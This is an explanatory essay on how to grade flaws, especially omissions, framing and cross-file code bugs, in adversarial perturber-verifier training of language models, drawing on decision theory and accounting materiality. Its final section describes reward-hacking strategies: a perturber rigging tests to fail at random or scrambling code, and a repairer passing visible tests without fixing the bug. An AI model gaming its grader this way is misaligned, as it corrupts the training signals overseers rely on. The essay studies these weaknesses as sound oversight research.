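# Grading non-local flaws by their effect on decisions and results

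## Flaws that no passage contains, and why they are hard to grade

Language models now check a good deal of work, including proofs, program code, clinical notes and research papers. One way to train a model to do this, called the verifier, is to pair it with a second model, called the perturber. The perturber inserts a flaw into a sound piece of work, and the verifier reports any flaws it finds. A grading procedure decides which model won, and reinforcement learning then updates both models to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. The perturber gets better at hiding flaws and the verifier gets better at finding them. Human experts who label mistakes are slow and expensive, while a perturber can keep producing new mistakes as the verifier masters the old ones. But because both models learn from the grades, wrong grades train them towards the wrong behavior.

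The idea grew out of prover-verifier games, in which a capable model writes solutions and a weaker one judges them. *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) describes a training method of this kind, which aims to produce a verifier that seldom accepts a wrong answer, even one the prover has optimised to fool it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, list these games with debate and critique as approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people struggle to check.

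*SPC* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) is a clear example of the perturber-verifier game. A "sneaky generator" rewrote one correct step in a step-by-step mathematical solution into a wrong one, and a critic judged whether the step was right. If the critic caught the error, it earned +1 and the generator −1. If it missed the error, the scores were reversed. The critic also saw untouched steps, so it couldn't win by calling everything wrong. During training, its accuracy on ProcessBench, a human-labelled test of error detection, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) used a similar set-up but gave the perturber +1 for a wrong step that passed as correct, 0 for a wrong step that the verifier caught, and −1 for a step that was still correct after the edit.

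In other versions, the task is to repair the flaw rather than report it. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), one role corrupts a chain of reasoning and the other has to reach the right answer from it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a single model inject bugs into real code repositories and then fix them, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, by 10.4 points. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model that attempts the same repairs. In one repository, training the injector yielded a bug that the student fixed in two of four attempts and the teacher fixed in all four, so the student had something to learn from the teacher.

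### A wrong number is easy to grade

Suppose the perturber changes one cell in a research report's table from 14% to 41%. This flaw is local, meaning that a single passage or line contains it. The sound and flawed versions differ only in that cell, so a program can grade the verifier by checking whether it points there.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to machine-learning papers. Language models produced 713 flawed copies, each with one inserted error meant to break one of the paper's main claims, and other models had to return the faulty excerpts. An answer counted if its wording overlapped enough with a passage in the key, or if a model acting as judge declared a match. Verifiers could return at most ten excerpts of limited length, so that they could not highlight the whole paper. The best verifier, GPT 5, found only 39.1% of the errors. Grading the answers was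 much easier. In 253 cases where two human annotators agreed on whether a model had found the error, the automatic score contradicted them 7 times.

Even here the key had to be extended. If a perturber alters the description of what an algorithm is for, the complexity that the paper states for it elsewhere may become wrong too, even though that sentence is unchanged. Xi and colleagues asked a model to list every excerpt that the error affected and added those excerpts to the key, which works as long as there are excerpts to list.

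### A summary with a hole in it

Suppose a one-page summary of a drug for chronic joint pain is written for patients deciding whether to take it. The sound version gives the dose, the cost, the pain relief patients had in a trial, and common side effects such as nausea. It also reports that about 1 patient in 100 suffered serious liver damage. The perturber deletes that sentence and edits the surrounding text so that the gap doesn't show.

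Everything left on the page is true. A grader trying to highlight the flaw might pick the paragraph on side effects, but every sentence in it is accurate and also appears in the sound version. The flaw is non-local, meaning that no single passage contains it.

The training system has a record of the deleted sentence, but the verifier never sees that sentence and cannot quote it, so a score based on overlapping wording has little to match. One verifier might report that the summary does not mention liver damage, another that the safety information looks thin, and a third that the trial was too short to establish safety. Somebody has to decide which of these count. The record also does not show whether the deletion matters, since the perturber could as easily have deleted the manufacturer's name. A summary is meant to leave out nearly everything in its sources, so an omission is not a flaw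 in itself.

Real reports have the same gap. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports in six general medical journals. Of these reports, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events, and 48% gave none on patients who withdrew because of an adverse event. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* found the same problem in trial abstracts. Software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations also leaves out information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects three published audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

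Researchers who grade translations solve this problem by creating text for annotators to mark. Under the guidelines in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators mark missing content on a stand-in word, "MISSING". In *SiniticMTError* (2025), annotators add the missing content to the translation, then highlight it as an omission and give it a severity label. Both methods rely on the source text, most of which a translation should carry over. The drug summary has no source that it should reproduce so fully. Its readers expect a selection, so the grader has to know what it should have included.

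Language models have been oddly bad at noticing what is missing from a document, so asking one to find omissions is an unreliable shortcut. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were gone. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When three of the models looked for inserted lines instead, they scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Marking the gaps with placeholders raised performance by 35.7% on average, but this requires already knowing where the gaps are.

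Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better at such a mechanical comparison, but the weakness was still present in 2026. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single error, and measured how often a model judge with the consultation transcript scored the faulty note lower. Chance would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. They ran these judges without any reasoning budget, which probably lowered the scores, and the lead author's company, Composo, runs similar judges commercially. Still, two of the designs showed the same gap with a model from another family. Outside medicine, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, reviewing answer keys, beat chance by 0.28 at catching items that did not belong and by 0.04 at recovering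 missing items.

The judges improved when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Unlike the judges, people may not be worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of planted errors in which physicians missed most of the omissions, but missed other errors about as often.

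### Flaws in design, framing and code

Omission is the clearest case of a non-local flaw, but a faulty study design is similar. Suppose researchers compare pupils who volunteered for a tutoring programme with pupils who did not, and credit the programme with the difference in exam results. The methods section accurately describes what they did, and the figures in the results table are correct, but the study lacks a comparison group of equally motivated pupils. A verifier could correctly object to the methods, the table or the conclusion.

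A document can mislead through its framing even when it includes all the facts. For example, a leaflet might open with the statement that a pill halves the risk of stroke, while a table on the back shows the risk falling from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Both are true, but the order and emphasis are misleading, because many readers will have made up their minds before they see the table.

Suppose a perturber changes a shared software function to return milliseconds instead of seconds, corrects most of the files that call it, and skips two. Each file looks reasonable when read alone. The wrong results come from lines the perturber never edited, and a programmer could fix the bug in either the function or the two skipped files. Perturbers do not produce such bugs unaided. Wei and colleagues found that plain prompting led to superficial one-line changes, so they set a minimum number of files that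 a bug had to touch.

### What a grader has to decide

Grading any of these flaws means answering three questions: whether the inserted change is a flaw, how severe it is, and whether the verifier's report identified it. When the flaw is a wrong number in a table, a quick look at the sound version shows both that there is an error and whether the verifier found it, so it is easy to treat the questions as one, but for the drug summary they need separate answers.

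Perturbers often fail to produce a flaw. Xi and colleagues had human annotators check 59 inserted errors from each of two models, and the annotators accepted 53 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 from GPT 5. The rejected ones did things like restate an assumption or point to a limitation that the paper already had. Omissions seem to fail more often. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a chosen fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

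A mistake here makes both rewards wrong. If the liver damage also appears in a table at the end of the drug summary, a grader who overlooks the table will count the deletion as a flaw, take a point from a verifier that rightly found nothing wrong, and give one to a perturber that did no harm. Over many rounds, such mistakes would teach the perturber to make harmless edits, because an honest verifier would not flag them.

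Severity has to be judged separately. A patient who never learns about the liver damage may take a drug that she would have refused, while leaving out the nausea would probably change little. In the games of Chen and colleagues and of Juneja and colleagues, the perturber gets the same reward for every valid error that the verifier misses, however severe the error is. Wei and colleagues vary the reward with the share of repair attempts that succeed. That share measures how hard a bug is to fix, but a bug can be hard to fix and do little damage.

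Graders do not agree on importance by default. Fox and colleagues asked two advanced models to grade the importance of the same clinical details and found agreement barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Under a written rubric that sorted facts into critical, supporting and peripheral, two models reached 0.66. The two runs used different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement.

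A verifier can reject flawed work for a bad reason or for no reason. Two of the judges in the same study gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a note was accurate and complete. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also about 32% of the complete notes. Counting every flag as a detection would therefore mostly reward verifiers for flagging often, whether or not a fact is missing. A complaint that the safety information "looks thin" poses the same problem, because it would fit many drug summaries, including sound ones. But a grader who requires the words "liver damage" would wrongly reject a report of "hepatic toxicity".

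An outcome test can answer these questions by putting the sound version and the flawed version to use and comparing the results. For the drug summary, a grader could give each version to a different group of readers, ask them whether they would take the drug, and count the bad choices. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of the flaw, meaning how much worse things go on average with the flawed version. Chen and colleagues used a test of this sort to decide whether a rewritten step was wrong at all. A model completed the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one, and the pair was used in the game only if at least 75% of the attempts succeeded from the original and none succeeded from the altered step. Wei and colleagues ran a program's tests before and after the bug was inserted, and required that some tests that had passed now fail.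 To grade a verifier's report, someone can revise the work as the report advises and check whether the harm disappears. The grader doesn't need to locate the flaw in the text for any of these tests.

The other way is expert annotation, in which people who know the subject inspect the work, judge whether it is flawed and how badly, and compare the verifier's report with what they found. A physician who knew the drug would notice that the summary never mentions the liver, call that a grave omission, and readily accept "hepatic toxicity" as a description of what is missing. Xi and colleagues used three graduate-level machine-learning researchers, two to a paper, and had them judge separately whether an inserted error was valid and whether each verifier had found it. Fox and colleagues used physicians to settle disputes between their automatic methods and to check the severity rubric, and no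 clinician's grade differed from the existing one by more than one step. An expert can do all this with one copy of the work, without waiting for anyone to act on it.

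## Defining the effect: which decision, whose decision, and compared with what

An outcome test estimates the difference in expected loss between the two versions of a piece of work:

effect of a flaw = expected loss with the flawed version − expected loss with the sound version

"Loss" can be any measure of how badly things turn out, such as money, months of pain or failed program runs. "Expected" means averaged over chance, because the same choice can end well for one patient and badly for the next. A positive effect means the flaw does harm, zero means it makes no difference to the expected loss, and a negative effect means readers do better with the flawed version.

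To compute a flaw's effect, a grader has to choose a decision, a reader, a version to compare with and a way of measuring the loss. The same deleted sentence can get quite different grades depending on these choices.

### A worked example

Suppose a treatment has a side effect that is much more common than the liver damage in the drug summary. For a patient, the benefit is worth 10 points, the side effect subtracts 40 if it happens, and declining the treatment is worth 0. The perturber deletes the true risk of the side effect from the sound leaflet. A patient who reads the flawed leaflet uses her own guess of 5% instead.

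If the true risk is 30%, the treatment is worth 10 − 0.30 × 40 = −2 on average. An informed patient declines and ends with 0. The uninformed patient calculates 10 − 0.05 × 40 = +8, accepts, and loses 2 on average, so the effect of the omission is 2.

If the true risk is 20%, the treatment is worth 10 − 0.20 × 40 = +2. Both patients accept, so the same omission does no harm, even though the uninformed patient is still badly wrong about the risk.

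Suppose another patient faces the same 20% risk, but the side effect would be a loss of 60 for her, perhaps because it numbs the fingers and she plays the piano for a living. The treatment is then worth 10 − 0.20 × 60 = −2, so she would decline if she knew the risk. Because she guesses 5%, she expects +7 and accepts, and the omission again leaves her 2 worse off.

The first patient should accept the treatment whenever the risk is below 25%, and the pianist whenever it is below about 17%. The omission does harm only when the true risk and the patient's guess fall on opposite sides of her cut-off. A warier patient, also with a cut-off of 25%, might guess that the risk is 35%. If it were really 30%, she would decline whether or not the leaflet stated the risk, so the omission would have no effect. If it were 20%, the omission would lead her to decline a treatment worth 2 that she would otherwise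 have accepted.

### The four choices

A missing liver warning may affect whether a patient takes a drug, but not whether she takes it as a tablet or a syrup. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (2025) argues that what people stand to gain or lose determines which facts are relevant to them, so findings about a chart's usefulness for one decision need not hold for another. It makes sense to specify the decision before the perturber starts work. Otherwise someone could defend almost any deletion as serious by finding a decision it affects. Deleting the manufacturer's name, for example, would matter to a patient who is boycotting the company.

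Readers differ in what they know and how they reason. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) had three experienced investors and three language models pick stocks using only a market report. With end-of-day reports, all three models were most accurate when they read what journalists had said, at 59% to 66%. Each of the three people was most accurate with one of two versions written by GPT-4o. Six readers are too few to show that people and models differ in general, but we can't assume without checking that a grade from one group applies to the other.

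The natural comparison is with the sound version, which the training system already has. Comparing the flawed summary with no summary would measure the value of the whole summary rather than the effect of the flaw. A drug summary that omits the liver warning still gives the dose and the pain relief, so readers may well be better off with it than with nothing. The grader also has to decide what other information the reader has. If a pharmacist tells every patient about the liver damage, omitting it from the summary does no harm.

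The last choice is the loss. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. In one version, booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late, while not booking earns −0.5 if it is on time and 0.8 if it is late. She should then book only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. In a simpler version, both mistakes are equally bad and the cut-off is 50%. She should therefore book a flight with a 40% chance of delay under the second set of payoffs but not under the first.

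Hullman and colleagues advise experimenters to tell participants the payoffs and grade them by those payoffs, since people who have to guess the goal will guess differently. They reviewed 39 studies that claimed to find shortcomings in how people decide with AI predictions, and only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best choice. An outcome test has the same weakness if its readers don't know what counts as a good result.

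They also recommend scoring a choice by its expected result. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad has not made a mistake even if it doesn't rain. This matters for a test of the leaflet because, at a true risk of 30%, seven in ten patients who accept the treatment escape the side effect and end up 10 points ahead. A grader who looked at a single patient's result would usually conclude that the omission had helped.

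Hullman and colleagues want to judge people, so they compare each choice with the best one possible using the information provided. By that standard, a patient who has good reason to assume a 5% risk does nothing wrong when she accepts. A grader using an outcome test is judging the leaflet, and so has to score both groups' choices using the true risk.

### What a missing fact is worth to an ideal reader

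Decision theorists call the worth of the deleted sentence its value of information: the amount by which it lowers the expected loss of someone who uses it as well as possible. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it for a person who already has some information, H, and then receives a further signal, A:

v(A | H) = lowest expected loss using H alone − lowest expected loss using H and A

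The definition was written with a doctor receiving advice from an AI system in mind, but it also fits a deleted sentence. Let A be the sentence, and let H be the rest of the document plus whatever the reader already knew. For an ideal reader, v(A | H) is the average effect of leaving the sentence out. It can't be negative, because an ideal reader who has no use for the sentence can ignore it.

The average here covers all the cases the reader might face. Suppose one treatment in six carries a 30% risk of the side effect and the other five carry none. A patient who knows only this is right to assume a 5% risk. Leaflets that state the risk save her 2 points on one treatment in six, so the information is worth a third of a point on average. An outcome grade for a particular leaflet is either 2 or 0, depending on which treatment it describes.

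The values of separate facts don't simply add up. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, where a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the patient has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both raise the alarm on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, the alarms justify it only together. Deleting either alarm from the patient's file would therefore lose all of their value, and deleting the other afterwards would lose nothing more. A grader who tested several deletions one at a time could badly misjudge their combined effect.

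*ComplLLM* (2026) already uses this kind of value in training. It fine-tunes language models to search text for useful signals that a decision-maker has not yet used, and to explain those signals.

The value of a fact depends on the decision, so it would help to know when one document is better than another for every decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied this problem for sources of information in general, using a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. The result, as stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with source 1 as with source 2, whatever her prior beliefs and losses, if and only if source 2 is a "garbling" of source 1. That means someone could produce source 2 from source 1 by discarding information or adding noise, without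 learning anything more about the world.

A deletion is a garbling, because anyone with the sound drug summary could make the flawed one by cutting the sentence about liver damage. So the deletion can't help an ideal reader on average, whatever she is deciding. But the theorem doesn't establish how much the deletion hurts her, and for many decisions it won't hurt her at all.

The result assumes that readers know how each source works. An ideal reader would know how often summaries leave out serious risks and would allow for it, but a real patient may believe that summaries always include them, and so treat a summary that lists none as evidence that the drug is safe.

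Many pairs of documents can't be ranked this way. If the perturber replaces the liver warning with a true warning that the drug causes drowsiness, nobody could reconstruct either version from the other. A lorry driver might be better off reading the altered summary, while a patient with liver disease might be better off reading the original. Whether the change does harm on average depends on who reads the summary.

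### Why framing needs a fallible reader

The stroke leaflet in the previous section opened with "halves the risk" and left the table of actual risks for the back. A sound version might put the table first. Anyone could turn one leaflet into the other by moving the text around, so each is at least as informative as the other. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) calls such sources Blackwell equivalent. An ideal reader takes in every page and isn't swayed by the order, so she makes equally good choices with both leaflets, and the framing has zero effect for her under any decision and any loss.

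*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proves a similar result for explanations of AI predictions. If an explanation is computed entirely from the inputs and the prediction that the user can already see, it can't improve on what a rational user could achieve without it.

Real readers may still do much worse with one leaflet than with the other. Their loss is the ideal reader's loss plus whatever their own mistakes cost them, so the effect of any flaw has two parts:

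effect = loss from missing information + change in the cost of readers' mistakes

The first part, the effect on an ideal reader, is zero for the stroke leaflet. The whole grade therefore comes from the second part, so experiments on framing need fallible readers.

Amin and colleagues prove a related formula, in which the benefit of AI advice to a person equals the value of its information minus a penalty for misusing it. Their proof covers certain losses, such as squared error, and measures the benefit against the best use of what the person knew before the advice arrived. If the penalty exceeds the value, the advice makes decisions worse. For instance, a doctor might treat an AI recommendation as independent confirmation of her diagnosis when it rests on the same test results she has already counted.

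For the same reason, deleting a true statement can help real readers. A summary might cite a favourable trial and then cite a review that relies on that trial. Some readers would count this as two pieces of evidence, and they might choose better if the summary cited only the trial.

Such mistakes can have large effects. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, while people's own decisions contained about 15%. When the same people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%.

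Hullman and colleagues sort mistakes by the step at which they happen. A reader can start from the wrong prior belief, fail to take in the information, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose an action that doesn't fit that conclusion. Someone who stops reading after "halves the risk" fails at the second step. Someone who studies the table but still thinks the benefit is large fails at the third. A statistician may make neither mistake, so the grader can't grade the framing flaw without specifying the readers.

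### A changed decision can be a better one

The number of readers who change their decision is a poor measure of harm, although using it avoids having to choose a loss function. The patient described earlier, for whom the side effect is a loss of 40, assumes a 5% risk. Whether the true risk is 26% or 60%, the omission leads her to accept a treatment that she would otherwise have declined, but she loses 0.4 on average at 26% and 14 at 60%.

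A flaw can also do harm without changing how many people accept. Different people read the two versions, so the grader usually sees only how many in each group accepted. Suppose the flawed leaflet leads ten patients to accept when they should decline, and another ten to decline when they should accept. The acceptance rate is the same in both groups, even though twenty people have chosen badly.

Sometimes the changed decision is better. At a true risk of 20%, accepting is worth 2, but mentioning the side effect might frighten some patients into declining. If the perturber deletes the mention, those patients accept and gain 2 on average, so the effect is −2, which is an improvement under the formula. A grader who counted changed decisions would record a serious flaw.

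Many people would call it a flaw anyway, because they believe patients have a right to know the risks. The formula can reflect this view only if the loss includes a penalty for choosing without that knowledge, and somebody has to decide how large that penalty should be.

### Materiality in accounting and securities law

Accountants and securities lawyers already judge omissions by how they affect decisions, and call a fact "material" if it matters enough. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements*, a guide to the international accounting standards, defines a fact as material if one could reasonably expect omitting, misstating or "obscuring" it to affect what the primary users of a company's reports decide. "Obscuring" includes some flaws of presentation, such as burying an important fact among trivial ones.

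The standards also specify which readers and decisions count. The primary users are existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors who have to rely on published reports. They decide whether to put money into the company or keep it there, and the company may expect them to know something about business and to read carefully. Under an earlier definition, information was material if omitting it "could" influence the decisions of "users". The present wording replaced that definition from January 2020 (IFRS Foundation, *IASB clarifies its definition of material*, 2018). XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, publishes the reasons for the change, including that almost anything could influence some user, however remote the possibility, and that the old definition did not specify the users' characteristics.

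In one of the guide's examples, twenty investors each hold 5% of the votes, and one wants to know how much the company spends in a particular place because he has another business there. The company may leave this out, since it doesn't matter to the others. By the same rule, a leaflet could ignore the pianist if few other patients shared her concern. The guide's rule is stricter for facts available elsewhere. A company that has explained an acquisition in a press release must still include the material facts in its accounts. A grader who followed this rule would test the drug summary as if there were no pharmacist to help.

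The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending that they sell TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued because the statement left out, among other things, that National's president chaired TSC's board. A lower court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, since managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A verifier that earned a point for every missing fact that might matter would have a similar incentive to produce long lists.

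The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Shareholders could already read in the statement that National owned 34% of the shares and had nominated five of the ten directors, so the Court would not treat the missing detail about the chairman as obviously material. In the terms used above, the detail may have had little value given the rest of the document.

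The judges considered something close to an outcome test, writing that in the abstract it would perhaps be best to find out whether the shareholders would have approved the deal if they had known everything. But nobody could establish that with certainty afterwards, so the judges did not require proof that the omission would have changed anyone's vote, and they resolved doubts in the shareholders' favour. A training system is better placed to run such a test, because it can give each version to new readers and compare what they do.

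Accountants have often treated errors below 5% as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the views of the US securities regulator's staff and is not a formal rule, accepts 5% only as a first step. A smaller error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, conceals a breach of a loan agreement or triggers a bonus for managers. In each case the error moves a result past a point at which somebody may act differently, much as a small change in risk can take a patient past her cut-off.

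Other exceptions concern what a fact reveals about the company. A small payment may be material if it was illegal. The staff also treat a deliberate misstatement as evidence of materiality, since managers who falsify a small figure presumably think investors would care about it. This evidence is weaker in a training game, because the perturber makes every edit deliberately, including the harmless ones. Under the IFRS guide, the numerical threshold can fall to zero. For example, a bank that holds almost no debt from a country in financial crisis may have to report that fact if its rivals hold a lot, because it shows investors how well the bank's managers avoided the risk.

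IPSASB's *Definition Material* (2025), written for public bodies, also defines information as material if leaving it out could influence how a public body accounts for itself to the people it serves and those who fund it, even if the omission affects no decision.

Materiality is also broader than the effect of a flaw because, under the IFRS guide, information is material if it could influence a decision, even if it wouldn't change it. A 20% risk of a serious side effect would surely be material to a patient considering treatment, but omitting it does her no harm if she would have accepted anyway. An outcome test comes closer to the legal rule when it averages over a realistic range of readers. Suppose treatment is worth 10 to every reader, the harm from the side effect would be 40 for half of them and 60 for the other half, and all of them assume a 5% risk. Leaving out the 20% figure then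 makes no difference to the first half but leaves the second half worse off by 2 each, since they would have refused treatment had they known, so the average loss is 1.

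## Grading flawed code by hidden tests

A computer can run the sound and flawed versions of a program under identical conditions, so a grader of code needs no human readers and no theory of how they reason. The loss is a failed test. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the milliseconds bug described earlier, a test might use one of the two files that still expect seconds to compute the length of a 90-second phone call, and it would fail when the result was 90,000 seconds. Someone still has to choose the tests, and a grader can detect only the flaws that those tests reach.

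### How Self-play SWE-RL defines and checks a bug

In Wei and colleagues' Self-play SWE-RL system, one model plays both roles. As the perturber, it receives a code repository, the folder of a project's files, and works out how to run the project's tests. It then submits five files. One contains the edits that insert the bug, and another lists the test files used to grade the code. Two more are scripts, one that runs those tests and one that turns the output into a list of passes and failures. The fifth contains edits that delete or weaken some of the tests so that they don't catch the bug.

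The weakened tests imitate those of ordinary software, in which bugs survive because no test covers them. The model's other role is to repair the code. It starts from the flawed code and the weakened tests, and receives the missing tests as a description of what the code should do. Wei and colleagues tried having the model describe the bugs in English instead, but the descriptions tended to be incoherent or to copy the tests.

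Before any repair attempt, a program checks the submission. The listed test files must exist in the original repository and include every test file that the fifth file alters. When the script runs on the sound version, a minimum number of tests must pass. The bug must change a minimum number of code files and cause a minimum number of those passing tests to fail. Some of those failures must disappear when the program swaps in the weakened tests.

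The last check, which Wei and colleagues call inverse mutation testing, applies to bugs spread over several files. The program records which tests the whole bug breaks. It then restores one changed file to its sound version, leaves the others flawed, and reruns the original tests. If at least one broken test now passes, that file contributes to the bug. The program puts the flawed file back and moves on to the next one. If it finds a file that doesn't contribute, it rejects the whole bug.

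### What the file-by-file check certifies

Suppose a records system checks a user's permission in one file when she clicks "delete", and again in another file before the database removes the record. The perturber removes both checks. A test in which an unauthorised user tries to delete a record now fails, because the record is deleted. Restoring either file blocks the deletion again, so the program accepts the bug. This is clearly a non-local flaw because neither edit does any harm without the other.

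Suppose an online shop calculates tax in one file and the delivery charge in another. The perturber breaks both, and the only test compares the total price of an order with the correct total. Restoring either file alone leaves the other amount wrong, so the test still fails and the program rejects the bug, even though both edits do harm. The same thing happens whenever either of two edits is enough to cause every failure.

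If the shop also had one test for tax and one for delivery, each restoration would make a failing test pass, and the program would accept the same bug.

| Bug | Only file A flawed | Only file B flawed | Both flawed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both permission checks removed | Test passes | Test passes | Test fails | Accepted |
| Tax and delivery wrong, one test of the total | Test fails | Test fails | Test fails | Rejected |
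| Tax and delivery wrong, a separate test of each | Tax test fails | Delivery test fails | Both tests fail | Accepted |

The check therefore shows that every changed file matters, but not that the flaw is non-local, since three unrelated one-line mistakes in three well-tested files would also pass.

The program would also reject the milliseconds bug, a realistic cross-file bug, because some of the perturber's edits were correct. Restoring the shared function makes the two forgotten files work again, so the file containing that function passes the check. But the perturber also correctly updated other files to expect milliseconds. Restoring one of those makes it treat milliseconds as seconds, which breaks something new and repairs nothing, so that file fails the check.

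A grader could keep both kinds of rejected bug by also counting a file if its edit alone breaks a test in the sound version. A wrong tax calculation makes the total wrong by itself, and a file that treats the function's result as milliseconds fails when the function still returns seconds. The same runs would identify bugs like the missing permission checks, where no single file's edit breaks anything. This roughly doubles the test runs for bugs that touch more than two files but adds none for two-file bugs, because restoring one file is the same as flawing only the other.

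### How the perturber earns its reward

A bug that passes every check goes to the repairer, which typically makes eight attempts. An attempt earns +1 if all the tests pass afterwards and −1 otherwise. The program first restores the original test files, so that the repairer can't win by editing them. It also removes the repository's history beforehand, since the sound code is in there. The perturber's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of attempts that succeed:

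- −1 if the bug fails any check
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s for anything in between

The perturber earns 0.55 for a bug that the repairer fixes in two of eight attempts (s = 0.25), 0.10 for one fixed in four of eight, and −0.35 for one fixed in six of eight. It earns the most, 0.775, when the repairer succeeds once in eight attempts, so the best bugs for the perturber are those the repairer can fix but rarely does.

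Eight attempts can't reliably tell "rarely" from "never". If the true chance of a successful repair is 5%, all eight attempts fail about two times in three, and the perturber then gets −0.8 for a bug that the repairer could sometimes fix. After averaging over this kind of luck, the reward peaks at a true solve rate of about a quarter. (Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2.)

The solve rate mattered little in one comparison. When Wei and colleagues ignored it and gave the perturber +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the trained models did almost as well. The researchers suspect that the perturber learns little about what makes a bug hard from the solve rate, which is a single noisy number. If so, most of the useful training signal came from the pass-or-fail checks.

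A grader could also make the reward reflect severity by counting the failed tests, but ten tests may all exercise one minor feature while a single test covers payments. To measure the flaw's effect more closely, the grader would have to weight each test by how often users run into the failure it detects and how much it harms them.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. Both benchmarks describe problems in English, which the self-play training never did, so the skill carried over to a different kind of task. These scores measure how well the model learned to repair code, so they are only indirect evidence that the grades on individual bugs were right.

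The instructions to the perturber also affected the results. Plain prompting produced one-line edits, even though it set a minimum number of files, and training on these edits worked worst. Asking the perturber to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, because the repairer had to understand the project to rebuild them. Mixing these removals with bugs made by undoing old fixes from the project's history worked best.

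### When the perturber chooses the tests

Wei and colleagues point out a weakness in their design: the perturber supplies the scripts that run and read the tests, so it has some control over how it is graded. If it could also write tests, it could include one that fails at random with whatever probability earns the highest reward. The repairer would then be unable to change the solve rate and would learn nothing. Even with fixed tests, the perturber could put the random failure in the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it. These strategies are theoretical, but Wei and colleagues consider them serious enough to recommend basing the game on real repositories and keeping the perturber close to its original instructions.

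The repairer also sees the full tests, so they are not hidden. It could write code that passes them without fixing the bug. Wei and colleagues didn't observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future. A game in which the verifier has to find the bug would need to withhold the tests anyway, since a failing test reveals much of the answer.

*SWE-growth* gives the perturber less of this control. It starts from 101 problems that developers had already resolved in 92 repositories, each with its own tests. The perturber's edit has to make those target tests fail while the other designated tests keep passing, so it can't just break the whole program. But *SWE-growth* doesn't describe a file-by-file check, so a valid bug could easily be local.

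The other change is the teacher, which doesn't learn during the game. In a preliminary study of 63 bugs, the student failed all four attempts on 47. Under the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, each of those would have earned −0.8 for being too hard. The teacher, also with four attempts, fixed 17 of the 47 at least once and 9 at least twice. A solve rate of zero may therefore reflect the student's limits, and the teacher's attempts help the grader distinguish a bug that is too hard for the student from one that may be hopelessly obscure.

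The perturber in *SWE-growth* earns a reward when its bug is useful for training, which means either that the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least half the time, or that the student sometimes succeeds and the teacher does better. Training with this reward made the perturber's bugs easier overall. The share that the student fixed in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%. This may be good for teaching, but it doesn't train the perturber to produce the most harmful or best-hidden flaws.

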